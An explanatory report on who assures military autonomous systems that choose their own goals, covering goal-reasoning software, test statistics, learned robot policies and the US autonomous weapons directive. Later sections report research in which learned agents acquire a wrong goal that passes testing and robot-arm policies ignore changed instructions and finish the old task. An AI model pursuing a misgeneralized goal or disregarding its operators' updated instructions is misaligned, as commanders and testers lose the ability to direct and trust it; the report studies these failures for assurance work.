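# Who must assure autonomous systems that choose their own goals: developers, acquisition officials, testers and commanders

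## What is being assured, and who are the four parties?

A military autonomous system is a machine that selects among courses of action without direct human instruction, in situations that its designers did not all foresee. It may operate on land, in the air, at sea or underwater. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Four parties share the work of assurance: the developer who builds the machine, the acquisition officials who buy it, the organisations that test it, and the commanders and operators who use it. Each holds some evidence that the others lack. Their division of labour developed around equipment that people steered, aimed and assigned to tasks, and it works less well when the machine makes some of the decisions about what to do next.

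### Automation and autonomy

An early autopilot could hold an aircraft on a given bearing and altitude with nobody touching the controls, but most engineers would call it automated rather than autonomous. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), written by a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes automated systems as governed by "prescriptive rules that permit no deviations" (quoted in C4ISRNET, 2016). An autonomous system composes several courses of action and chooses among them to achieve a goal, based on its information about the world, itself and its situation. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a short guide from Britain's defence research laboratory, distinguishes autonomous systems by their ability to cope with situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. Armed forces want the systems for this ability, which also makes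 them hard to assure.

Autonomy is also distinct from artificial intelligence, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and AI as one means of carrying it out. A vehicle can be autonomous even if its navigation software picks routes using complicated hand-written rules and no machine learning.

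Labels of this sort have worked poorly in practice. When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI, none said yes, though the Center's own count was several hundred. This account comes from *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body that works for the US government. Budgets or politics may partly explain why no programme said yes, but the episode persuaded Porter and colleagues to set the labels aside and ask which decisions a given machine makes.

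### A hypothetical patrol vessel

An invented case helps to keep those decisions apart. An uncrewed patrol vessel, about the size of a small fishing boat, works a stretch of coastal water. It surveys the seabed, investigates unknown contacts (objects its sensors have detected but its software cannot yet identify), and helps ships in distress. People chose these three tasks, drew the boundary of the patrol area, and set standing limits, such as how close the vessel may come to another ship. Within those limits, the vessel may switch between tasks by itself. An operator ashore can watch it and call it off as long as the radio link holds.

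The vessel is unarmed at first. A later version carries a weapon, which brings it under Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to that policy, as US senator Gallego (2026) noted in a letter of concern to the defence secretary.

Something close to the rescue task has already happened. MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026) describes how a Corsair, a 24-foot uncrewed Navy boat, found two soldiers whose helicopter had come down off Oman and carried them to a place where another helicopter could hoist them up. ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members* (2026) calls the rescue the first of its kind. A military spokesman said the boat was chosen because it was nearby and capable, which suggests that people chose it, whereas software would make that choice on the patrol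 vessel.

### Three kinds of decision

Porter and colleagues use "decision" to mean only a selection among alternatives, without implying awareness. They build on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 theory of problem solving. In that theory, a task is a space of possible states, and a procedure is anything that moves the solver from one state to another. To solve the task, a person or machine must have a goal, form some picture of the present state, and pick a procedure that leads towards the goal. Each of these steps is a decision that designers can assign to people or to the machine.

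Porter and colleagues use the term "executive autonomy" for setting goals or constraints. These are "should" decisions, such as that the patrol vessel should stop surveying and go to the aid of another ship, and that it should keep clear of swimmers on the way. Perceptual autonomy is judging what the situation is, such as whether the contact is a ship in distress or a fishing boat with its engine off. Procedural autonomy is choosing the next action, such as which course to steer and at what speed.

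A machine can make one of these three kinds of decision without making the others. An autopilot only chooses actions. A pressure-triggered landmine, on this account, makes a perceptual decision, since it "judges" whether a valid target is present. The Defense Science Board's definition would class the same mine as automated, because the mine follows a rule that permits no deviation. The two definitions differ mostly because they serve different purposes. Porter and colleagues wanted theirs to cover anything that might need unusual tests, though they concede that a simple mine does not need them. For a machine that picks its own tasks, the Board's narrower sense of "autonomous" is more useful, and the three kinds of decision can describe what that autonomy consists of.

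They also advise testers to ask about each task separately instead of grading the whole machine. In their example, a person orders a machine to clear a minefield. The machine might then be free to choose its path and decide which objects are mines, while a human decides whether to remove them, perhaps because the machine cannot assess the risk to bystanders. A tester would learn almost nothing from hearing this machine called "partially autonomous."

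Porter and colleagues warn against ranking the three kinds with goal-setting as the most dangerous. A machine that never sets a goal can still mistake an ambulance for a tank, and a misjudged target may do as much harm as a badly chosen goal. Complex tasks do not always need goal-setting either. Software can learn to play an elaborate video game by choosing actions from moment to moment, when its only goal is to win and people supplied that goal.

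### How the machine gets from sensor to action

The three kinds of decision cover what a machine decides, and a second model, common in military writing, describes the sequence of steps it follows in deciding. John Boyd, an American colonel, described people at work in complex surroundings as repeating a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, treat a machine as autonomous when it runs its own loop and that loop is more than trivial, especially in orienting and deciding. They rename the parts to distinguish them from human thought. Perception collects data and builds a model of the surroundings. Reasoning extrapolates from that model to events, intentions and things the sensors have missed. Selection identifies the available courses of action and picks one.

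The patrol vessel is in the middle of a survey when its radar returns an echo that drifts with the current and its radio receives a broken transmission. Perception turns these into a contact at a certain position and a possible distress call. Through reasoning, the system infers that the call probably came from that contact, which probably has no engine power. Selection then weighs the unfinished survey against a rescue, switches the task and sets a course. The vessel turns, its sensors supply new data, and the loop begins again.

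The Department of Defense guidebook works through a similar loop for an undersea vehicle and makes two points about assurance. First, orienting and deciding happen entirely in software, so testers can explore them in simulation, whereas observing and acting involve the physical world. Second, the stages depend on one another, so a miscalibrated sensor or a late signal can cause a serious fault later in the loop, and a machine can fail even though each component works when tested alone.

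Some designs already include software that ranks goals and chooses between competing courses of action, but the initial algorithms define the options. The patrol vessel can drop its survey for a rescue because its designers provided for both, but it cannot decide on its own to start patrolling for smugglers, which they did not provide for.

### From choosing the route to choosing the task

Real systems fall at different points between a machine that chooses only its route and one that chooses its task. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) surveys several of the best documented, which are weapons. The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 are closer to the machine that chooses only its route. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and a drone that lost its radio link could adjust its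 flight path and use computer vision to find and rank targets.

The Israeli Harpy is further along. Since the early 1990s, it has been able to detect and attack enemy radar transmitters. People set the type of target, and the Harpy finds the specific one. Ukrainian intelligence says the Russian V2U has a broader version of this ability and can perceive, select and attack targets without an operator, but this account comes from Russia's wartime enemy and deserves some caution. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

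Each of these machines has a single job. It may select a target, which is a small goal inside an assigned mission, but it does not decide whether to hunt, survey or rescue. The patrol vessel has more choice, but it still chooses from a list that people wrote. No publicly known military system sets its own goals without human limits. Porter and colleagues expected in 2020 that designers would keep supplying the higher-level goals and let machines set sub-goals within a well-defined mission, and the systems made public since then fit that expectation. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of these systems, makes the same assumption when it defines AI as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives".

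A machine's place on the scale also depends on whether we judge it by what it can do or by what its owners let it do. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly run a whole mission cycle alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security concludes that the choice to let a weapon act alone is part of what makes it autonomous. Porter and colleagues want testers to judge a machine by its capability. Their case is stronger for testing, because nobody can settle a machine's permitted use until tests have shown how far to trust it. Permitted use is the commander's concern, and it can change overnight without any change to the machine.

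### The vocabulary of evidence

Dstl describes assurance as a compelling case for a system's trustworthiness, based partly on how the developers worked and partly on how the finished product performs. Assurance is not a guarantee, and Dstl's guide adds that people who have found no evidence against a system probably have not looked hard enough. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it and states the assumptions.

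Verification checks the system against its specification, and validation checks that the specification serves the real need. Suppose the patrol vessel's specification requires it to turn towards any distress call within two minutes. Engineers verify this by timing the turn. Validation means determining whether a navy wants a vessel that abandons its survey for every distress call, including false ones an enemy sends.

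Developmental testing finds faults and checks the design against the specification while the system is still being developed. Tate and Sparrow describe its purposes as characterising how a system behaves, diagnosing why it misbehaves and certifying that it is ready for the next stage. In operational testing, an independent body has typical users operate the system in realistic conditions and judges whether it is fit for its mission. Fielding makes the system available for operational use rather than trials and exercises.

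### The four parties

The developer, usually a company under contract, has the machine first. It chooses the sensors, algorithms and training data, and so determines the options from which the machine will later choose. It also knows which examples the software learned from, which designs failed, and which odd behaviour engineers patched before any official saw it. The patrol vessel's developer, for example, knows how much weight the software gives to a faint distress call against a half-finished survey, which an outsider could not tell from watching the vessel turn.

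Acquisition officials are the second party, and they do much of their work before the system is built. The programme manager, who runs the purchase and answers for its cost, schedule and performance, decides what the contract requires, including what evidence the developer must hand over. Under the Department of Defense manual, the programme manager must ensure that operational testers get the training data and the technical specifications of the AI models, and must plan what will trigger new tests after fielding. This official also knows what the state has paid for, what rights it holds and what a delay would cost. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who answers directly to top leadership.

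Test organisations decide how to test the machine and what conclusions the results support. Government developmental testers look for faults as the design matures. Operational test agencies judge how the system performs when its users operate it. For major programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon official independent of the buyers, oversees their work. Their reports inform other officials' decision on whether to field a system. Only testers know how the machine performs on data its developer has never seen. The manual requires them to keep an independent set of test data that shares no example with the training data, and to withhold it from the developer. For the patrol vessel, this set might include recorded distress calls, some genuine and some faked.

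Commanders and operators receive the machine last. The commander decides whether to send it, where, with which tasks enabled and under what limits. The operator supervises it and intervenes when something looks wrong. They know the details of the actual mission, such as this week's weather, the fishing fleet that has moved into the area and what the adversary has started to do. They need the other parties to tell them the operating envelope, which is the set of conditions, places, times and tasks for which there is evidence that the system behaves acceptably. The American organisation for this role is also new. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes preparations for a command that Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

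With older equipment, users could manage many of the risks that the design did not address. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a rifle, whose safety certificate covers whether it will burn its user or explode in the user's face. Armies address the risk that a soldier will fire it at friendly troops by screening and training the soldier. When the machine chooses, its design has to do much of what screening and training did, and the Department of Defense guidebook accordingly describes safety responsibility as moving from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. A captain can drill a crew until their judgement is familiar, but the commander of the patrol vessel has to rely on judgement that the developer built in and the testers sampled, perhaps years earlier and in other waters.

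## Why does choosing its own goals make a system harder to assure?

When testers have only sampled a machine's judgement, how far a commander can rely on it depends on how the machine arrives at a goal. Much of the research on software that selects goals, known as "goal reasoning," comes from the US Naval Research Laboratory. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, reviews the laboratory's work and describes such software as worth having when the operator is sometimes out of reach and nobody can list in advance the right goal for every situation. Aha also calls it "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained." One possible constraint is a run-time monitor, a simpler component that overrides unsafe choices, but assurance still requires evidence about the choices themselves.

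### How a machine changes its goal

Many of the laboratory's systems follow a cycle called goal-driven autonomy. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) describes a trial of it in a Navy training simulator. A planner turns the current goal into a series of actions and predicts what the sensors should report after each one. The software then compares these predictions with observations. When they differ, it looks for a cause, forms a goal suited to that cause, ranks it against the other pending goals, and sends the highest-ranked goal back to the planner.

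The patrol vessel looked for a cause of the drifting echo and broken radio call because its survey plan had predicted open water and a quiet radio. Any step in the cycle can go wrong while the others work. For example, a fishing boat with its engine off also contradicts the prediction but needs no rescue. *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, by Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, treats telling harmless surprises from real problems as a separate research problem.

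The laboratory has run the cycle at sea. A small underwater vehicle was surveying part of Chesapeake Bay when its software received signs of a simulated vessel. When the only sign was engine noise, the software explained the noise but did not adopt a new goal. When it received sonar pings, it inferred that a hostile vessel was searching for the vehicle, and the vehicle retreated to a safe point. People had written the rules that gave each goal its priority. Aha reports that the vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all 6 trials in the water. Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018), who ran the tests, describe the work as preliminary.

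Software can also learn those priorities. *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) describes an agent that learned, for example, when to break off a voyage to help a ship in distress. It stored past situations, each with the goal an expert had recommended and an "intensity" for how much that goal mattered. Each situation contained 40 to 70 facts, of which typically one to five were relevant. The agent could therefore pick the right goal for a bad reason, such as sheltering a ship from a storm partly because of where a helicopter happened to be.

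The "expert" in these tests was a program that answered the agent's queries and criticised its mistakes. When the program criticised every mistake, the agent reached 90% of the performance of hand-written rules after 5 practice trials in one scenario and 15 in another. Without criticism, the agent sometimes failed catastrophically because it made an early wrong assumption that it could not correct through its own queries.

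Systems that choose their own goals still work mostly in narrow domains. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes goal formulation as largely domain-specific. But even a short list of goals is enough to cause problems for assurance.

### A small change in an estimate

Suppose the patrol vessel's software assigns a value of 10 to finishing the survey and 40 to a genuine rescue. It multiplies the 40 by its estimated probability that the distress is real. If the estimate is 0.2, the rescue scores 8 and the vessel continues its survey. If another radio burst raises the estimate to 0.3, the rescue scores 12 and the vessel leaves its survey. *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* describes a more elaborate system of this kind, which weighs the reward of a goal against its cost.

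The two scores are equal at an estimate of 0.25, so a rise from 0.24 to 0.26 changes the choice, and with it where the vessel goes, which ships it approaches and what it leaves undone. A much larger rise, from 0.3 to 0.9, does not change the choice. In route planning, a small change can also switch the route from one side of an island to the other, but the vessel is still doing the job its operator expects.

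A small error in perception can now have a large effect. If the software's estimates run 0.05 too high, the vessel will wrongly abandon its survey for every call whose proper estimate lies between 0.20 and 0.25. The values matter as much as the estimate. Raising the survey's value from 10 to 12 moves the crossover from 0.25 to 0.3. This may look like routine tuning, but it also determines how many false alarms the navy will tolerate, since three calls in four are false at a well-calibrated estimate of 0.25.

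An estimate that hovers around 0.25 would make the vessel switch back and forth between goals. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a new goal to outscore the current one by some margin. With a margin of one point, the vessel leaves the survey only when the estimate exceeds 0.275 and returns to it only when the estimate falls below 0.225. Between those values, its goal depends on what it was already doing. A tester who recreates the same sea, contact and radio call can then see two different behaviours, both correct, and so has to reproduce the vessel's recent history too.

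### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its runs. The chance that it gets through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean record would be surprising from a system that bad, and testers can state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p. They therefore need

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

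runs without a failure. For a failure rate below 1 in 100, this comes to 299 runs, and for 1 in 1,000 it comes to 2,995. A rough rule is three divided by p. One failure along the way raises the 299 to 473. By the same formula, the underwater vehicle's six clean trials in the water show only that its failure rate is below about 39%, and the 25 simulated ones bring this down to about 11% for the simulator.

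A machine with one task needs one such bound. The patrol vessel has three tasks and six possible switches between them, since going from survey to rescue is a different manoeuvre from going back. If each task and each switch needs its own bound, the nine bounds require 2,691 clean runs at the 1-in-100 level, or 26,955 at 1 in 1,000. One vessel making two runs a day would need nearly four years for the smaller number and about 37 for the larger. Testers who want 95% confidence that all nine bounds hold together at the 1-in-100 level need 517 clean runs for each, or 4,653 in total. Counted this way, k tasks require k² bounds, so ten tasks require 100.

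Simulation and other methods can reduce the number of live runs. A developer might also argue that the total is too high, because the same steering and collision-avoidance software runs whatever the goal, so evidence from one switch should count towards the next. That is reasonable if someone can show that the software is shared and that changing the goal doesn't affect how it behaves. Recent experiments on learned systems suggest that this shouldn't be assumed without testing.

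### Robot arms that finish the old task

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, studied neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In their main test, they told a simulated robot arm to fetch one of two identical bowls, one on a stove and one on a cabinet, then at a chosen moment told it to fetch the other instead. When the instruction changed at the very start, two networks, π0 and π0.5, obeyed the new instruction in 80 of 80 trials. When it changed only 15 control steps later, they obeyed in 2 of 80, although the gripper was still 20 to 40 steps from closing on a bowl.

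Both networks did each task well when nobody interrupted them. π0 succeeded in 115 of 120 runs. π0.5 succeeded in all 120, so by the formula above its failure rate is below about 2.5%. A tester who saw only those runs would not have known that switching between tasks almost never worked. When π0.5 failed to switch, it usually completed the old task, and in most other cases it stalled.

The cause lies in the training data, in which people demonstrated each task from start to finish under a single instruction. Once the arm in a demonstration has moved towards one bowl, the picture reveals which task is under way, so a network can predict the next movement without using the instruction. Li and colleagues prove that, from that point on, a network that ignores the instruction gets the same training score as one that uses it. More demonstrations of the same kind would therefore not remove the fault.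 Moving the arm to a position typical of the new task before handing control back raised π0.5's success rate from 1.2% to 93.1%, and returning the arm to its starting pose and beginning again reached 90.0%. Both methods still fail much more often than once in a hundred attempts.

Performance on one kind of switch also did not predict performance on another. On a second group of tasks, π0.5 followed only 12 of 48 switches to a different object at step 20. When only the object's destination changed, it succeeded in all 48 trials up to step 40.

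People supplied the new goals in these experiments, and a simulated robot arm is very different from a boat. But if the patrol vessel's goal-selection software passed its choice to a learned controller with the same fault, the log would show a rescue under way while the vessel kept to its survey lines. Li and colleagues point out that better planning at the higher level cannot help if the lower level does not respond. Hand-written steering software would avoid this particular fault, which is one reason testers need to know how the developer built the vessel.

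Two other papers on robot policies show that a completed task may reveal little about the goal behind it. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), when researchers put a random noun into the instruction, success rates on one group of tasks still ranged from 49.0% to 81.5%. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) cites earlier findings that some policies carry out a default task when the instruction is blank or gibberish. It also cites a contrary result, in which one policy completed a swapped task in 97% of episodes when the new instruction was given from the start.

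### Why the sample may not match the mission

The formula for clean runs holds only if the test runs come from the same mix of situations as the missions. Suppose the patrol vessel fails once in 1,000 calm daytime surveys and once in 20 night rescues. If night rescues make up 2% of the tests, the overall failure rate is about 0.2%. If they make up 20% of real missions, the same vessel fails about 1.1% of the time, more than five times as often.

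When a machine has an assigned task, the people who assign it largely determine the mix of situations it meets. A survey vessel meets whatever lies along its survey lines. A vessel that can choose to answer distress calls helps to determine what it meets next, because it goes to places where ships get into distress, which tend to have bad weather, rocks or other traffic. Lowering its crossover for answering a call from 0.25 to 0.2 would send it to more doubtful calls, and the earlier tests would have covered a different mix of situations. An adversary who learns what attracts the vessel can also use that knowledge to choose the situations it meets.

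A change to a single component can have a similar effect. Aha describes software that flies simulated combat aircraft and changes its goals as a fight develops. With its full set of discrepancy checks, the software changed goals about five times as often as a version that watched only for incoming missiles. The full version also performed much better, winning 165 and losing 5 of 200 simulated fights against software that experts had helped design. Armed forces have good reason to want that ability, but an upgrade that improves it can also multiply the goal changes that need evidence.

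A system that learns its goal can also learn the wrong one when the situations that would reveal the difference are rare in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner, so an agent that learned "go to the corner" would score almost as well as one that learned "go to the cheese." The two goals lead to different behavior only when the cheese is somewhere else.

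They prove that this can defeat ordinary training. No training method finds a perfect policy, so every method tolerates some shortfall. If the share of mazes that separate the two goals is no larger than that shortfall, an agent that heads for the corner can count as successfully trained. It can also pass testing. If one maze in 1,000 separates the goals, a random sample of 299 mazes will include no such maze about 74% of the time.

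In the experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn mazes learned the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared them with agents trained by searching for mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. Those agents learned the wrong goal less often, but still sometimes did. The method assumes that such mazes can appear in training and that the reward is correct when they do. For the patrol vessel, somebody would need to build situations that separate "help people in danger" from "approach anything that transmits a distress signal", and know what the vessel should do in each.

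An agent with the wrong goal may look competent. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an agent that has learned to travel to a green square, while its programmer believes it is travelling to a goal square. They warn that accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it assumes that future data will resemble past data. Researchers are still working out how to predict such errors. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to infer from an agent's training history which of two objects it will prefer in an unfamiliar setting.

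### The case against testing in sequence

Two papers from the Institute for Defense Analyses argue that such systems need a different kind of evidence. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) start from what they call the state-space explosion. A system's behaviour depends on its current inputs, the contents of its memory, its mission and the actions open to it, and there are far too many combinations to test. If just 40 of the facts recorded by the naval agent that learned when to help a ship could each be true or false independently, they would allow about a trillion situations.

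Sparrow and colleagues argue that testing a sample of states fails for these systems because nobody knows the distribution from which to sample, even without an adversary. This seems more important than their point about the number of states, since much ordinary software also has too many to test exhaustively, and pollsters manage with a sample of a large population. The sampling problem is especially serious for a machine whose choices alter the distribution. Sparrow and colleagues do not extend the argument to every automatic device. Anti-lock brakes, for example, compare a simple sensor reading with a threshold, and existing tests handle them well.

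The papers also note that armed forces already accept some equipment on grounds other than testing. For systems that contain explosives, officials typically want the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a million or one in ten million. Demonstrating even the one-in-a-million limit by testing would take about three million runs without a failure, so engineers rely on analysis. This precedent shows that a reasoned argument can replace testing when testing would take an impossible number of runs. It is less reassuring about autonomous systems because engineers understand how explosives behave, whereas Sparrow and colleagues say that no general theory predicts which inputs will trigger behaviour that the designers never anticipated.

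Their proposals therefore concentrate on examining the system's internal process. If the patrol vessel ignores a ship in distress, testers cannot tell from mission results alone whether it missed the call, misunderstood it or ranked it too low. In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, Tate (2019) gives the example of a vehicle that hits a tree. It may have failed to see the tree, to recognise it as one, to register that trees are impassable or to plan a path around it, or it may have hit the tree to avoid something worse. Testers should record enough of the internal process to distinguish these explanations. Tate argues that if a system keeps doing the right thing for the right reasons, testers can have some confidence in how it will behave in situations they never tried.

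The robot-arm experiments suggest some caution in reading those reasons. In one failed switch, π0.5's internal measurements showed that it still gave the instruction 92% of the attention it had given at the start, but its movements showed only 13% of the change in direction that the new instruction required. A tester who looked only at attention would have concluded that the instruction was still guiding the arm. Sparrow and colleagues list the instruments for such diagnosis among the open problems.

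They also want testers to look for failures instead of sampling at random, by concentrating on inputs where a small change produces a large change in output. For the patrol vessel, a hundred runs with estimates close to the crossover at 0.25 would probably show more about goal selection than a thousand with estimates near 0 or 1. Those hundred runs would not give a failure rate for ordinary missions, because testers would have chosen them for their difficulty. An assurance case can use evidence from both targeted and random tests, provided that it keeps the two separate.

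Tate calls the overall approach evidence-based licensure. A certifying authority would license a system for stated conditions, using evidence that accumulates from early development through operational use. Developmental, operational and acceptance testing would no longer be separate stages. This would suit a system that nobody can finish testing, but it would also disrupt how the four parties divide the work. They could share a single body of evidence while the operational testers stayed independent and kept some test data to themselves, but only if the arrangement were carefully designed.

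### What about human commanders?

Navies do not test human commanders exhaustively either. They give command of warships to people whom they have observed in a tiny fraction of the situations a commander may face, and those people sometimes choose badly. Requiring proof of the patrol vessel's behaviour in every situation would set a standard that no captain could meet. Tate accepts this and bases the proposal on the driving licence, which covers a certain kind of vehicle. A car driver's licence, for example, does not extend to motorcycles or heavy trucks.

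But machines lack a captain's common sense, and those with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, perhaps at the same time, as Sparrow and colleagues point out. Suppose a faked distress call would fool one commander in a hundred. If an adversary sent it to a hundred ships with human commanders, it would divert about one. A hundred vessels with identical software might all ignore it or all turn towards it, and an adversary who found a call that worked could use it again the next day.

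Because every copy of the software is the same, a test of one copy is evidence about all of them. Engineers can also run the software through a situation a thousand times with small variations, which they could never do with a captain. Machines are therefore easier to test than people in some respects, but they are harder to generalise about. A driving examiner can watch a candidate for less than an hour and infer years of acceptable driving because the examiner already knows a lot about people, such as that someone who stops for one pedestrian will stop for another in different clothes. Nobody knows that much about the patrol vessel, so its developer and testers have to supply the missing knowledge as evidence.

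## Who decides that an autonomous weapon may be developed and fielded?

For most equipment, officials in the United States' ordinary acquisition process judge whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead. For certain autonomous weapons, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must also agree, once before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for this senior review.

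The Directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over a weapon's use of force, but it does not require a person to confirm each target or approve firing. It also does not define "appropriate". A commander who sets the area, hours and type of target before launch might be exercising enough judgement for one weapon and far too little for another.

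### Which weapons need the review

The review applies to weapons that can "select and engage targets" by themselves after someone has activated them, with no further action from an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may do almost everything else itself, including finding and tracking possible targets, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and steering to the target.

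An operator can also select a "specific target group", which can be a particular flotilla but not a type of ship. If the armed patrol vessel's operator marks four boats leaving a harbour and the vessel decides which to hit first, the vessel is acting semi-autonomously. If the operator tells it to attack any boat of the same model, it is acting autonomously, because it finds the individual boats itself. By this test the Israeli Harpy is an autonomous weapon, since people set only the type of target. The Ukrainian quadcopters whose operators picked target groups on their screens would probably count as semi-autonomous.

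Four kinds of weapon skip the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided that nobody intends them to operate in an autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels deployed on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as radio jamming.

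Except for those for semi-autonomous weapons, these exemptions cover only attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment and not people. "Supervised" means an operator can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Exempt weapons must still go through the verification, validation and testing that the Directive requires for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

A weapon whose capabilities meet the definition of an autonomous weapon may still be exempt from review as semi-autonomous, depending on how its owners intend to use it. A service that bought a drone capable of attacking on its own, as Anduril's Altius reportedly is, could argue that the drone needed no review if operators would choose every target. If the service later wanted the drone to choose targets itself, it would need a review, because commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without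 the senior officials' approval.

The service that wants the weapon makes the first decision about whether it is exempt from review. It submits only the weapons that need approval, and acquisition guidance is supposed to require it to document any finding that a weapon is exempt. An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if a service or another defence body asks. A programme manager who is behind schedule therefore has some reason to describe a weapon as semi-autonomous, and the three officials may never see that description.

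### Choosing a goal does not trigger the review

None of these rules depends on whether the machine chooses its own goals. The Directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to the patrol vessel. It also excludes mines and cyber weapons.

Suppose the navy fits the vessel with a gun that fires only at targets its operator has selected. The vessel is now a semi-autonomous weapon system, but it still needs no senior review. If the gun can also shoot down incoming drones on its own, under supervision, the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels applies. The vessel needs the three officials' approval once the navy intends it to pick out and attack other boats on its own. The goal-selection software could be the same in all these versions.

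A machine's choice of goal can lead to the use of force even when a person selects the target. For example, the vessel with the operator-aimed gun might leave its survey to answer a distress call that an adversary has faked, and arrive among hostile patrol boats. Its operator would then have seconds to decide whether to fire. The operator would still select the target, as the exemption requires, even though the vessel's choice of goal led to the confrontation. The Directive would require testers to look for unanticipated behaviour in this version of the vessel, but no senior official would have to consider the results.

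The narrow trigger is defensible. Three officials cannot examine every robot that reorders its own tasks. Attacking the wrong boat is also usually worse than abandoning a survey, and a machine can make that mistake without setting a goal. But most evidence about goal selection is then left to ordinary acquisition, where its quality depends largely on what the programme manager put in the contract.

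### The two gates

Three officials must each approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must both approve it again, as must the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

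A working group advises the three officials during a review. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has a seat on it, as do the Pentagon's general counsel and chief AI officer, but the Director is not one of the three officials. Only government employees and serving military personnel may join the group, so the developer's evidence reaches the officials through other people.

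For the largest programmes, formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review, which ends the stage of maturing the technology. Engineers can therefore build and try out early prototypes before the weapon is approved for formal development. Using the weapon in operations requires approval for fielding even if it is still called a prototype, because the Directive counts a prototype in operational use as fielded.

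The officials verify seven items at each gate. Some subjects come up at both, and others at only one:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design has the capabilities people need to exercise it | The system, its controls, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed people to exercise it |
| Limits on an attack | The design keeps attacks within a time, area and other limits that match the commander's intentions; otherwise the weapon stops or seeks operator input | No separate item |
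| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design addresses and minimises both the chance and the consequences of failure | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including adversary action | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and have demonstrated that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
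| Training | No separate item | Adequate training and doctrine exist, and operators and commanders use them |
| Controls | No separate item | Trained operators can understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
| AI principles | Plans exist to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | Use of the AI will comply with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

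At the first approval, officials mostly judge a design. They need to see only plans for testing and for following the AI principles. The only work that must already be finished is a preliminary legal review. This is hard to avoid, because a weapon that does not yet exist cannot have test results. But officials can tell little at this stage about how a learned system will behave, because its behaviour depends on training that may not have happened yet.

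The second gate requires a demonstration that people can exercise judgement over the weapon and that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. Safety and security measures must be in place, and training must be in use. The AI requirement is still a statement about the future.

The fielding list has no separate item for whether the weapon stays within its limits on time and area. But the Directive's general policy still requires testing to provide confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within such limits, or else stop or get further input from its operator. The risk to bystanders is still covered, but less directly, through the legal review and the requirement that people be able to use the weapon in accordance with the law of war.

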